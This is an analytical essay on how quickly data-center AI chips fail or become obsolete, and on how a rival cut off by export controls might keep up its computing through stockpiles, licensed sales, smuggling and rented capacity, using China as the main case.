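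Failure counts from Meta's older research clusters are also hard to convert into numbers of dead GPUs. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 11 months of operation in two clusters with a total of 24,000 A100s. One cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other had 2.3. If each failure had been a dead GPU, the clusters would have lost 30% and 11% of their GPUs a year. But the counts include failures of network links, file systems and drivers, and the rate in the larger cluster varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 as particular bugs appeared and were fixed. GPU replacements are a better indicator of attrition. Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster, perhaps because it used them more heavily.

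Few GPU errors on Delta meant a dead chip. Cui and colleagues counted 63,253 errors, more than half of them from a single GPU. Operators could clear most of the errors by resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Only 31 errors were cases of a GPU "falling off the bus", meaning that the server lost contact with it. Even if all 31 meant dead chips, and the six GPUs with double-bit errors also died, Delta lost less than 2% of its GPUs a year. Delta's GPUs were busy only 40 to 50% of the time, however, so a heavily used AI cluster might lose a larger share.

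Some published failure rates are higher, but it is unclear exactly what they count. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the language model BLOOM. That would be 14 to 27% a year if every failure was permanent. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2 to 5% of its AI hardware failed each month and that much of the failed hardware needed repair by the vendor. If IBM was counting eight-GPU servers, and each failure was one dead GPU, then 3 to 7.5% of GPUs failed a year.

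### "Three years at most"

The article with the 9% figure also contains a much more dramatic claim, that data-center GPUs last "three years at most". If only a tenth of them survived that long, more than half of the remaining stock would have to fail every year. Shilov attributed the claim to an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and warned that he could not verify the source. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated it with a similar warning. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* later cited the architect without the warning, as evidence that technical analyses had "converged" on one to three years.

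Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the claim to a screenshot that an anonymous investor posted on Twitter. It seems to show part of an interview, probably for Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders to answer analysts' questions. Goedecke points out that people paid this way have a reason to sound confident. The architect said he thought the lifespan "will be three years at most" under constant heavy use, but the quotation includes no failure counts.

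Meta's data make the claim hard to believe. If H100s lasted two years on average and failed at a steady rate, about 1,200 of Meta's 16,384 would have failed during the 54 days. Meta recorded only 268 interruptions from GPU faults of every kind. Older machines did not fail in large numbers in their second or third year, which is evidence against the possibility that Meta's chips, which were new, would all wear out at that age.

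Several large operators have kept AI chips running for much longer than three years. Goedecke found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy a second set of GPUs for Summit, which ran more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s from 2018 to 2024. In February 2026 the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs working at full load. These cases show that three years is not a maximum lifespan, but they don't give an attrition rate, because AWS may have replaced dead GPUs inside servers that it kept, and Google's old TPUs are the ones that survived.

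### What happened to Titan's GPUs

Titan provides the best evidence on lifespan, because researchers followed individual GPUs for years. It had 18,688 GPUs, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. The data came from failure logs and repeated inventories of serial numbers, according to *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations* (2025), so the researchers knew where each GPU sat and how long it lasted. Some GPUs were still working when Oak Ridge removed them or shut Titan down, so we know only that they would have lasted longer than the time observed. Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical research, can use this partial information.

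How long a GPU lasted depended heavily on cooling. Cold air entered each cabinet at the bottom and warmed as it rose past three cages of GPUs. Goedecke read the survival rates for the bottom cage off a chart in the study. More than 95% of the GPUs in that cage survived three years. At six years, more than 90% still worked in the coolest positions and just over 60% in the warmest, or average losses of under 2% and about 8% a year. GPUs in the top cage did worse.

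*SSH-Net* (2026) uses a cleaned version of the Titan data with 19,319 GPUs, more than Titan's 18,688 because it includes replacements. Of these, 1,127 first failed by falling off the bus and 3,093 by a double-bit memory error, 22% in all. Dividing the 4,220 failures by 100,000 GPU-years gives roughly 4% a year. The rate is approximate because the cleaned data may not cover every GPU in the original study and healthy GPUs can have a double-bit error.

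But the failure rate of Titan's GPUs varied widely over time. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, report that at first only one GPU failed each week, or 0.3% a year. The rate began to climb in the middle of 2015, and at its worst Titan lost 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, equivalent to 23% of the machine a year. The chips themselves were not faulty. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* explains that a resistor was corroding on the circuit boards around them. Hotter boards failed more often.

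Oak Ridge then replaced about 9,500 GPUs, half of Titan's total. Nvidia had stopped making that model and had to find or manufacture more, which an owner under embargo could not have arranged. In an example based on Titan, Zimmer and colleagues assumed that the half with new GPUs lost one a day, or about 4% a year, and the half with old GPUs lost five a day, or about 20% a year. If Titan had kept losing 12 GPUs a day without replacing any, half of its GPUs would have failed in a little over two years.

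Oak Ridge first removed the GPUs that Nvidia predicted were most likely to fail. If many of them would soon have failed, the replacements may have made the survival curves look better, although the researchers tried to correct for this.

Titan's GPUs also differed from modern AI chips. They had no high-bandwidth memory, which is now the leading cause of GPU interruptions at Meta, and used much less power than the H100's 700 watts. The survey that cites the BLOOM figures suggests that rushed development and higher power consumption have made recent GPUs more error-prone. Nobody yet knows how Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100, will wear out, because the first Blackwell machines are only about two years old.

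### What an owner without replacements would do

A cloud company that can replace its GPUs runs them hard to earn back their cost quickly, but an owner that cannot replace its chips would have reason to run them cooler and slower. The power that a processor uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to clock speed times the square of voltage, so reducing clock speed and voltage by 10% each cuts that power by 27%. A chip that ran at 80°C with cooling water at 30°C would then run at about 67°C. By Black's equation, its wires would last about three times as long.

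Running chips more slowly to extend their life immediately reduces computing power. Slowing 1,000 chips by 10% loses as much computing power as removing 100 of them. If it cut attrition from 5% to 2.5% a year, the owner would have more computing power than at full speed only after about four years. Slowing the chips reduces performance less for work in which the processor often waits for data from memory. Better cooling is preferable because it extends a chip's life without slowing it.

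The owner would also repair what it could. Many servers that keep failing have a fault outside the GPU. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 such servers in Meta's research clusters, and the GPU was the cause in only 28% of cases. The others had problems with ordinary memory, power supplies, network cards and similar parts, which are much easier to buy than GPUs. Technicians can also replace small components on a GPU's circuit board. High-bandwidth memory is much harder to replace because it sits in the same package as the processor. If a stack fails, the owner will usually lose the whole chip or have to run it with less memory.

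Owners would use parts from dead servers to keep the rest running. Suppose an owner has 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each, and 5% of the GPUs fail in a year. The 400 dead GPUs will be scattered over about 340 servers. If a server could not run with a missing GPU and nobody moved the working ones, the owner would lose a third of its computing power. But if technicians move the working GPUs together, the remaining 7,600 fill 950 servers, and the other 50 servers provide spare boards, fans and power supplies. This will be harder with newer machines such as Nvidia's GB200, where Kokolis and colleagues expect the unit of repair to be a rack rather than a server.

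Unreliable chips can still do useful work if the owner chooses their jobs carefully. After the replacements at Oak Ridge, Zimmer and colleagues changed Titan's scheduling so that large jobs got more of the stable GPUs and small jobs more of the old ones. Software can also reduce the training time lost to failures. Meta uses a method developed by Salpekar and colleagues to divide the GPUs in a training job into groups, so that when one GPU fails, only its group has to restart. On about 100,000 GPUs, this raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

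These measures work well against scattered failures but not against a defect that affects a whole batch, as happened on Titan. Parts from dead machines then have the same defect, and cooling only delays the failures. Oak Ridge replaced whole GPU modules because the resistor was hard to repair. An owner with no replacements would have had more reason to try, but would have had to repair thousands of boards.

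Faulty software can also affect a whole stock of hardware at once. A driver bug was the main cause of failed jobs on one of Meta's research clusters in late 2023, and in the newer training job a firmware bug left storage drives unable to record data. Such bugs rarely destroy a GPU, but they could disrupt a rival's work for longer if the rival no longer received the manufacturer's updates.

### A low, a middle and a high rate

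A reasonable low estimate is that 2% of chips fail each year. GPUs in Titan's coolest positions failed slightly less often than this over six years, and so did Delta's, even if we count every suspicious fault as a dead chip. An owner might achieve this rate if it cooled its chips well, didn't overwork them and had the luck to avoid serious hardware defects.

The middle estimate is that 4% of chips fail each year. This matches the average for Titan and falls within the 3 to 5% calculated from Meta's newer job by counting every GPU interruption as a dead chip. That method probably overstates the losses, but Meta's removal of suspect GPUs hides others. The 5% used in the 1,000-chip example is therefore a little high, but plausible.

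The high estimate is 9% a year, which is the Llama 3 figure taken at face value. It is close to the losses in the warmest positions of Titan's bottom cage and a little above the top of the range that IBM's figures might imply. Chips that run hot around the clock, and whose owner cannot repair them well, could plausibly fail this fast.

A shared defect should be estimated separately, because it can raise the annual failure rate to 20% or more for a few years among the chips that have it. An owner with several generations of chips from different makers would lose less than one that had bought a single model. All of these estimates also come from machines no more than about seven years old. If modern chips begin to wear out in their eighth or tenth year, losses could rise sharply even for a rival that had lost only 2% a year until then.

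## When a working chip is too old to be useful

At a failure rate of 4% a year, about 85% of a rival's chips would still work after four years. Many people in the industry would nevertheless call a four-year-old AI chip obsolete, and they may mean either of two things. A chip is economically obsolete when running it costs more than its output is worth. It is competitively obsolete when its owner can no longer match those with newer chips, even if the chip still earns a profit. An embargo makes economic obsolescence less likely, because the owner has nothing better to run, but competitive obsolescence more likely, because everyone else can still upgrade.

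### When switching a chip off pays

In mid-October 2026 customers were paying about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). They presumably expected its output to be worth at least that much. The chip draws up to 700 watts. Let us assume that cooling and the chip's share of the rest of the server double this to 1.4 kilowatts, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour:

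cost of electricity = 1.4 × $0.10 = $0.14 an hour

0.14 / 2.74 ≈ 5%

The value of the chip's output would have to fall by 95% before switching it off saved money. If electricity cost three times as much, the value would still have to fall by 85%.

An owner may have costs besides electricity. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, of which only $0.05 is electricity. Most of the rest is colocation, or rent for space in someone else's data center. A six-year-old A100 rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, so its output would have to lose 61 to 75% of its value before running it cost more than it earned. Zeoli uses the same $0.40 for an H100, whose output would have to lose 85%. But an owner that has its own building, and no newer chips to put in it, saves nothing on space by switching old ones off. For a rival under embargo, the cost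 of electricity is therefore closer to the right threshold.

The price of renting an A100 has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020, when Amazon first offered it at $4.10 an hour. If the H100's price fell at that rate from $2.74, it would take almost ten years to reach $0.40 and fifteen to reach $0.14. If 4% of the chips failed each year, a third would have failed within ten years, so most would still be working when their rent no longer covered the cost of their space.

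Old chips could lose value much faster if new chips made AI work very cheap. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a post by Mihir Kshirsagar, director of a Princeton technology policy clinic, cites an index that rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips as about 25 times more efficient than older ones. If the price of AI work fell 25-fold, an H100's output would be worth 11 cents an hour, less than its electricity costs. Actual rents are much higher. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its hourly price in October 2026 to $4.50 for the H100 and $9.50 for the B300, a Blackwell chip, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Customers who pay those prices value a B300 at about twice an H100. New chips are expensive and in short supply, so their efficiency lowers the price of AI work only gradually.

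Even under a chip embargo, that price could fall in the rival's country if people there could still buy AI services from the controller's companies. Cheap imports could then make the old chips unprofitable. A government that wanted its own AI systems might have to block the imports or subsidize the chips.

### Why owners retire chips that still pay

Cloud companies retire chips that still work, usually because they are short of power. A data center has a fixed electricity connection, and enlarging it can take years, so an old chip takes up power that a new one could use better. By Zeoli's account, Google shut down its last rentable P100s, an Nvidia chip from 2016, in September 2026, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight years. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working.

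One megawatt can run about 700 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. At $2.74 an hour each, together they earn about $1,900 an hour. If new chips did three times as much work per kilowatt and the price of that work stayed the same, the same megawatt would earn about $34 million more a year. The owner would have to pay for the new chips out of that, but it could easily be worth scrapping H100s that still rented for many times their running cost. The owner could also sell the old chips, though Princeton CITP points out that a buyer needs spare power and cooling too, and the companies that have them are often the ones selling.

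For an owner under embargo who can't get newer chips, removing an H100 only leaves a kilowatt of power unused. The owner will keep the chip running until it breaks or its output is worth less than the electricity it uses. As other chips fail, they also free up power, so the owner doesn't have to shut off some working chips to power others.

### What happened to rents in 2026

Scarcity should also raise the value of old chips, and 2026 offers a partial test. H100 rents had been falling for two years, from more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 to $1.70 on a one-year contract in October 2025. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, most people in the market expected another steep drop as Blackwell chips arrived. Princeton CITP argued in December 2025 that rents of $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100 barely covered running costs. But if Zeoli's figure of $0.40 an hour for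 running costs is right, the H100 was still renting for about five times what it cost to run.

Rents rose instead, because demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips. One-year H100 contracts reached $2.35 by March. In October, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published data showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since January and that even A100 rents had risen (Asianet Newsable, *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*). A Russian report on the same data, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54% for the H100 and 9% for the A100, but it may confuse the rise since January with a comparison to a depreciation schedule. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the same month that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after writing them off (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness.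 Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). CoreWeave signed a contract in August to rent out A100s until 2029, when the design will be nine years old.

China comes closer to an embargo, since American rules already ban the newest chips there. A server with eight B300s sold there for about $3 million in late November, compared with $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026). Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found prices of up to $3.4 million and a higher markup, at five to six times the American price. One reseller in Shenzhen had no B300 servers to sell or rent and could offer nothing better than an H200, H100 or A100.

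But old chips did not cost more to rent in China than in the United States. A100s in the Yangtze River Delta rented for an average of 6.77 yuan an hour, or just under $1, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*. A supplier quoted about $2 an hour for H100s in Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, though that was for a five-year lease, and longer leases are cheaper. Rents for the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, fell 9% between August and September, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. Chinese companies could still rent the newest chips abroad and Huawei's chips at home, so these prices may understate the effect of a complete cut-off. But they show that a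 shortage of new chips need not make every old chip more valuable. The A100's rent was still more than twice Zeoli's estimate of its running cost, so owners had no reason to switch it off.

An embargo can also lower rents everywhere else. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that after Washington moved in November to stop Asian data centers from serving Chinese customers, the data centers sought American customers and the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a wider surplus. If that surplus lasts, owners outside the embargo will retire old chips sooner, while the rival will still have no replacements.

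### Book life and working life

Much of the public argument about how long AI chips last is about accounting. A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the server's expected life in its accounts, which is called depreciation. The big cloud companies used to assume a life of three or four years and now mostly assume five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). In early 2025, Amazon shortened its assumed life for some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own for most servers to five and a half. Meta's change cut its reported depreciation for that year by $2.9 billion.

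Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the American housing crash of 2008, says the longer lives are wrong and will hide $176 billion of costs between 2026 and 2028. Kshirsagar, who worries about competition, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. A $40 billion hardware purchase costs about $13 billion a year when spread over three years and half that over six. If three years is right, he argues, the big companies can sell AI services too cheaply for some years and lock in customers before the true costs appear.

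Cooper is unconvinced that the lives are too long. Under accounting rules, a chip's useful life is how long a particular company expects to use it, so two companies with different plans can properly choose different lives for the same chip. Zeoli thinks both sides have missed how unevenly a chip earns money. He calculates that an H100 bought in 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, earned half its expected six-year income in the first two years. If rents held up, it would still bring in about $12,000 a year after running costs in years four to six.

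An embargoed owner can't use any of these figures to decide when to stop using a chip. The purchase price is already spent, and writing it off over three years or six does not change what the chip can earn. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes the price of buying the same computing power new from a chip's "value in use", meaning what it will earn for its present owner. The price falls quickly as technology improves, but whether to keep running a chip depends on its value in use. The price of new computing power normally limits that value, because the owner could buy a better chip instead, but an embargo removes this limit.

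### How long chips train the largest models

Chips stop being competitive before they wear out. Epoch AI measured how long each chip design stayed in use for the largest training runs, from the chip's release to the publication of the last "frontier" model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if, when published, it was among the ten trained with the most computing up to then. It left out any design used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again. Among recent designs, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next on the same chip were shorter than seven months.

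For the five designs since Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but researchers then used more kinds of chip, and each design trained only about two frontier models. Five designs is a small sample, and Epoch AI does not know which chips trained some of the models. The figures are also slightly too high, because developers often publish a model weeks or months after training ends.

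A chip's useful life for frontier training is counted from when its design goes on sale. An owner that bought its chips two years after that would, at the median, get less than two years of frontier training out of them. A rival's stock is a mixture of designs, so some of its chips would already be near the end of their useful life when the cut-off began.

Epoch AI's figures also reflect choices that developers made while newer chips were on sale. They stopped using the V100 for their biggest models because they could buy something better. A rival that could not would keep using old chips for longer, but it would need many more of them. If performance per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, a new chip does the work of about six released 3.9 years earlier. To match a training run on 100,000 new chips in the same time, the rival would have to link about 600,000 old ones, power them all and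 cope with far more failures during the run. A rival with a large enough stock could do this for a while, but fewer rivals could as the controller's largest runs grew.

The rival could also use fewer chips for longer. A run that needs 600,000 old chips for three months needs only 150,000 for a year, if nothing goes wrong. But by the time it finished, the leading developers would probably have moved on to a better model. A longer run is therefore useful to a rival that wants a particular capability, but not to one that wants to keep up with the leader.

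### What better software gives back

Old chips also become more useful as training methods improve. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing, for example by choosing better training data or changing the model's internal design. Barnett puts the reduction at 3- to 60-fold a year, based on papers by Ho and Scher published between 2024 and 2026. Over two years, the reduction at the high end is 400 times that at the low end. The range is probably so wide because people differ on what they count as the same ability, and on whether they include the savings from training a new model on a stronger model's answers.

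Even at the low figure of a threefold gain per year, methods improve much faster than hardware. Over 3.9 years, they improve about 72-fold, while performance per chip rises about sixfold. An old chip with today's methods is therefore about twelve times better for reaching a fixed level of ability than a new chip with the methods of 3.9 years ago.

But the controller's developers can use the same methods. If both sides learn of them at the same time, the ratio of their effective computing power still equals the ratio of their hardware. Better software then lets a rival do more with its old chips but does not help it catch up.

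The rival does worse if it learns of new methods late or has to rely on its own discoveries. If it learned of every new method a year after the controller, it would need three times as much computing for the same result at the low rate of progress, and sixty times as much at the high rate. This handicap stays the same as long as the delay does. If the rival had to rely on its own discoveries, and its yearly gain was twofold while the controller's was threefold, the gap would grow by half every year and reach a factor of 3.4 after three years.

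A rival cut off from new chips could still learn new ideas from abroad, because researchers publish papers, change employers and release models that anybody can download and study. The controller's companies could keep more of their work secret, but the rival's own researchers would still make discoveries. Those researchers would be at some disadvantage, because testing a new training method takes computing power, and some methods depend on features that old chips lack. The A100, for instance, has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that the H100 introduced to speed up AI work. Barnett also raises the possibility of AI models that can do AI research themselves. A rival with such a model could look for better methods by running it, without a large training run.

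Other improvements make the chip itself faster at the same task. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) describes a note in which the research firm Alpine Macro says that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Some of these improvements come from the manufacturer, Nvidia, which eventually stops supporting old designs. In August 2025 it released a version of CUDA, the software that programmers use to control its chips, that no longer supported the V100. Even without an embargo, owners can expect little further help from Nvidia after eight years.

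### Running models on old chips

A rival can still run good models after it loses the ability to train the leading ones. Alpine Macro's analysts argue that having more chips can often make up for their lower quality when running models. Training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but separate copies of a finished model can serve separate users, so doubling the number of old chips roughly doubles the number of answers.

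Each copy of a model does need enough memory to hold its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. A copy would therefore need at least thirteen A100s or H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice two servers with eight chips each. Four B300s, with 288 gigabytes each, would be enough. A rival with 10,000 working H100s could run about 600 copies of such a model, each serving many users at once.

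The old chips would do worse on long tasks. Li's figures on AI agents suggest that new hardware's advantage in that kind of work has grown faster than its rated speed. Models may also become so large that one copy fills dozens of old chips, and moving data between so many servers would slow every answer. The quality of the rival's models would depend on what others released. If the controller's companies and everyone else stopped publishing new weights, the rival would have to keep using the last ones it had downloaded or train its own on its remaining hardware.

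## Stockpiles, smuggling and rented computing

China is the only large test so far of what happens when a controller stops selling AI chips to a rival. The United States banned exports of the best chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules many times since. Chinese companies still kept adding foreign-made compute. They stocked up before bans took effect, bought weaker chips that the rules still allowed, smuggled in banned chips, and rented others abroad.

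### Buying ahead

Buyers who expect a ban can stock up before it takes effect. Press reports had made the US controls on HBM predictable for months before the Commerce Department announced them on 2 December 2024, and companies then had until 31 December to comply. According to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China in those few weeks. By the deadline China had about 13 million stacks, enough for the 1.6 million Ascend chips mentioned earlier.

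Huawei also had a reserve of dies, the bare processors cut from a wafer. American rules forbade TSMC to make them for Huawei, which obtained more than 2.9 million through intermediaries. Patel and colleagues argue that without this "die bank", Huawei would have made far fewer Ascend chips than the 1.3 million they count for 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, they expected the dies to last until about the middle of 2026 and the foreign HBM only until the end of 2025. On that forecast, stockpiling delayed the effect of the HBM ban by about a year. Any dies left when the HBM ran out would be of little use until Huawei found more memory.

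A reserve of finished chips works differently, because the owner can run them immediately. Suppose an owner has 1,000 working chips and 100 spares, and 4% of running chips fail each year. If it keeps the spares in a warehouse and installs one whenever a chip fails, it will have 1,000 working chips for 30 months. If it installs all 1,100 on the first day, the number falls to 1,000 after 28 months, but the owner has more computing power until then. Storing finished chips therefore makes sense mainly for an owner that lacks the electricity or space to run them.

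Stored chips should keep for years, because electromigration, insulation breakdown and solder fatigue all need current, voltage or repeated heating, and a chip in a sealed bag has none of these. The main dangers are corrosion of the metal contacts and moisture, which seeps into a package and can crack it when a factory later heats it for soldering. Storage in dry nitrogen prevents most of this damage, and electronics firms keep dies this way for many years to support old products. Finished boards have more parts that can fail, and a flaw like Titan's corroding resistors might keep getting worse in a warehouse with poor air. Measurements for AI chips in long storage are hard to find, but a reserve will probably become obsolete before it decays. If performance per chip keeps growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, a chip stored for five years will do about a tenth of the work of a new one.

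### Sales that the controller allowed

China bought many of its Nvidia chips legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the first ban. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, whose slower links between chips kept them under the new limits, and sold about 240,000 of them in the year before Washington banned those as well. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, and China bought about 1.5 million of them. China's legal purchases, including a few AMD chips, total about 460,000 H100-equivalents. That figure understates their value for running finished models, which the H20 arguably does better than the H100, according to ChinaTalk.

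In April 2025 the American government began to require a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. Three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). China then restricted H20 imports itself, to push its companies toward Chinese chips.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, with "25%" going to the United States, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). Under a January 2026 rule, officials review each licence application case by case instead of presuming they will refuse it. Nvidia and AMD applied to ship 3.4 million chips between December and May, according to Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*. The nearly 880,000 approvals mentioned earlier were about a quarter of that.

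Sales of these chips remain possible with a licence, but very few chips have arrived. In July, the official in charge of export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and Nvidia later halted them. Beijing also discourages purchases of American chips, although it made exceptions this year for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

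If the approved chips had arrived, they would have offset much of the effect of restricting China's supply. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the approvals were worth roughly 880,000 H100-equivalents, almost twice everything China had bought legally before. China has about 2 million H100-equivalents in the country. If 4% fail each year, it loses 80,000, so one round of licences would have covered eleven years of losses. A controller that takes a quarter of the price also has a financial reason to keep selling, and may not have to give up chips of its own. IFP argues that new H200 production takes factory capacity from better chips, but it found only weak evidence that selling H200s already in stock would deprive American buyers.

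### How much smuggling there has been

The smuggling estimate quoted earlier, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The median is roughly a third of the compute in China, and Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The group based these numbers on two estimates of the trade, one from chips that left legitimate supply chains and one from chips on sale in China.

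For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and press investigations that together involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites accounted for only about 86,000. Both cases were still allegations when Epoch AI wrote, and its model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

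Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. It chose a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10% to 80%. After discounting for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, it reached a median estimate of 530,000. The assumed detection rate adds more uncertainty than any other assumption on this side of the estimate. The true total is not far above the alleged total if reporters and prosecutors have found most of the big schemes, but several times larger if they have found only a tenth.

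The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150 that year, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips, and added about a fifth for chips that bypass the dealers. The median estimate was 700,000.

Epoch AI combined the two estimates by drawing random values from each and averaging them, with more weight on the first. Averaging narrows the range, which is reasonable if the errors in the two estimates are independent. They may not be, because both estimates depend heavily on what the same few newspapers found.

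Two earlier estimates are lower but well within this range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk added 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to that figure, for a two-year total of 452,000. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is higher mostly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which count for far more than H100s. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, since ChinaTalk reused the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method. A single event can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's figure for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro case became public.

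Customs data provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. Smugglers have to deceive customs officers in Malaysia, but selling the chips is legal in China, so importers there have less reason to lie. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, and Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling.

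Some methods are as simple as mislabelling a shipment. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, declared as electronic components, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport (Reuters' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*). The officers linked the same syndicate to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit (roughly $25 million) in total, which is less than 1% of the gap in the trade records. C4ADS (2026) used public records to trace shipments of Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Those shipments were worth only $13.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware, but C4ADS concludes that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

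### Would a total cut-off reduce it?

A total cut-off would make smuggling harder, because smugglers need someone who can buy chips legally. Both large cases involved companies that had ordinary access to Nvidia hardware and allegedly passed it on. If the controller supplied only data centers on its own territory, smugglers could not pose as Malaysian or Singaporean buyers. Anyone diverting new chips would have to steal them from inspected sites or smuggle them out of the controller's country.

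But the chips already abroad would remain. By Epoch AI's count, about 18% of the compute supplied since 2022 is located outside the United States and China, nearly twice China's share. Cutting off supply at the factory would not stop the owners of those chips from selling them. Countries that had just lost their own supply might also be less willing to police exports for the controller. However, they would be running short of chips too, and could not replace any they sold.

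Higher prices would encourage more smuggling to the rival. Smuggling grew after the United States restricted the H20, and the Financial Times reported sales of more than $1 billion of smuggled chips in the three months the restriction lasted. A server with eight B300s already costs about $2 million more in China than in the United States, which is more than enough to cover transport, forged documents and bribes to customs officers. Replacing worn-out chips would also take relatively few servers. A server with eight B200s is worth about 20 H100-equivalents, so 4,000 such servers a year, or eleven a day, would replace the 80,000 H100-equivalents that China might lose to wear.

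A total cut-off would probably reduce smuggling, because smugglers could not get new chips at any price if nobody outside the controller's territory received them. Smuggling would take some years to fall very far, since smugglers could still buy from the stock in third countries while it lasted. A partial cut-off like the present one increases smuggling, because it raises the price in China and leaves dozens of countries where smugglers can buy.

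### Computing power for rent

A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a Malaysian or American data center and send its work over the internet. This lets it use the newest chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China, and someone else has to replace them when they fail.

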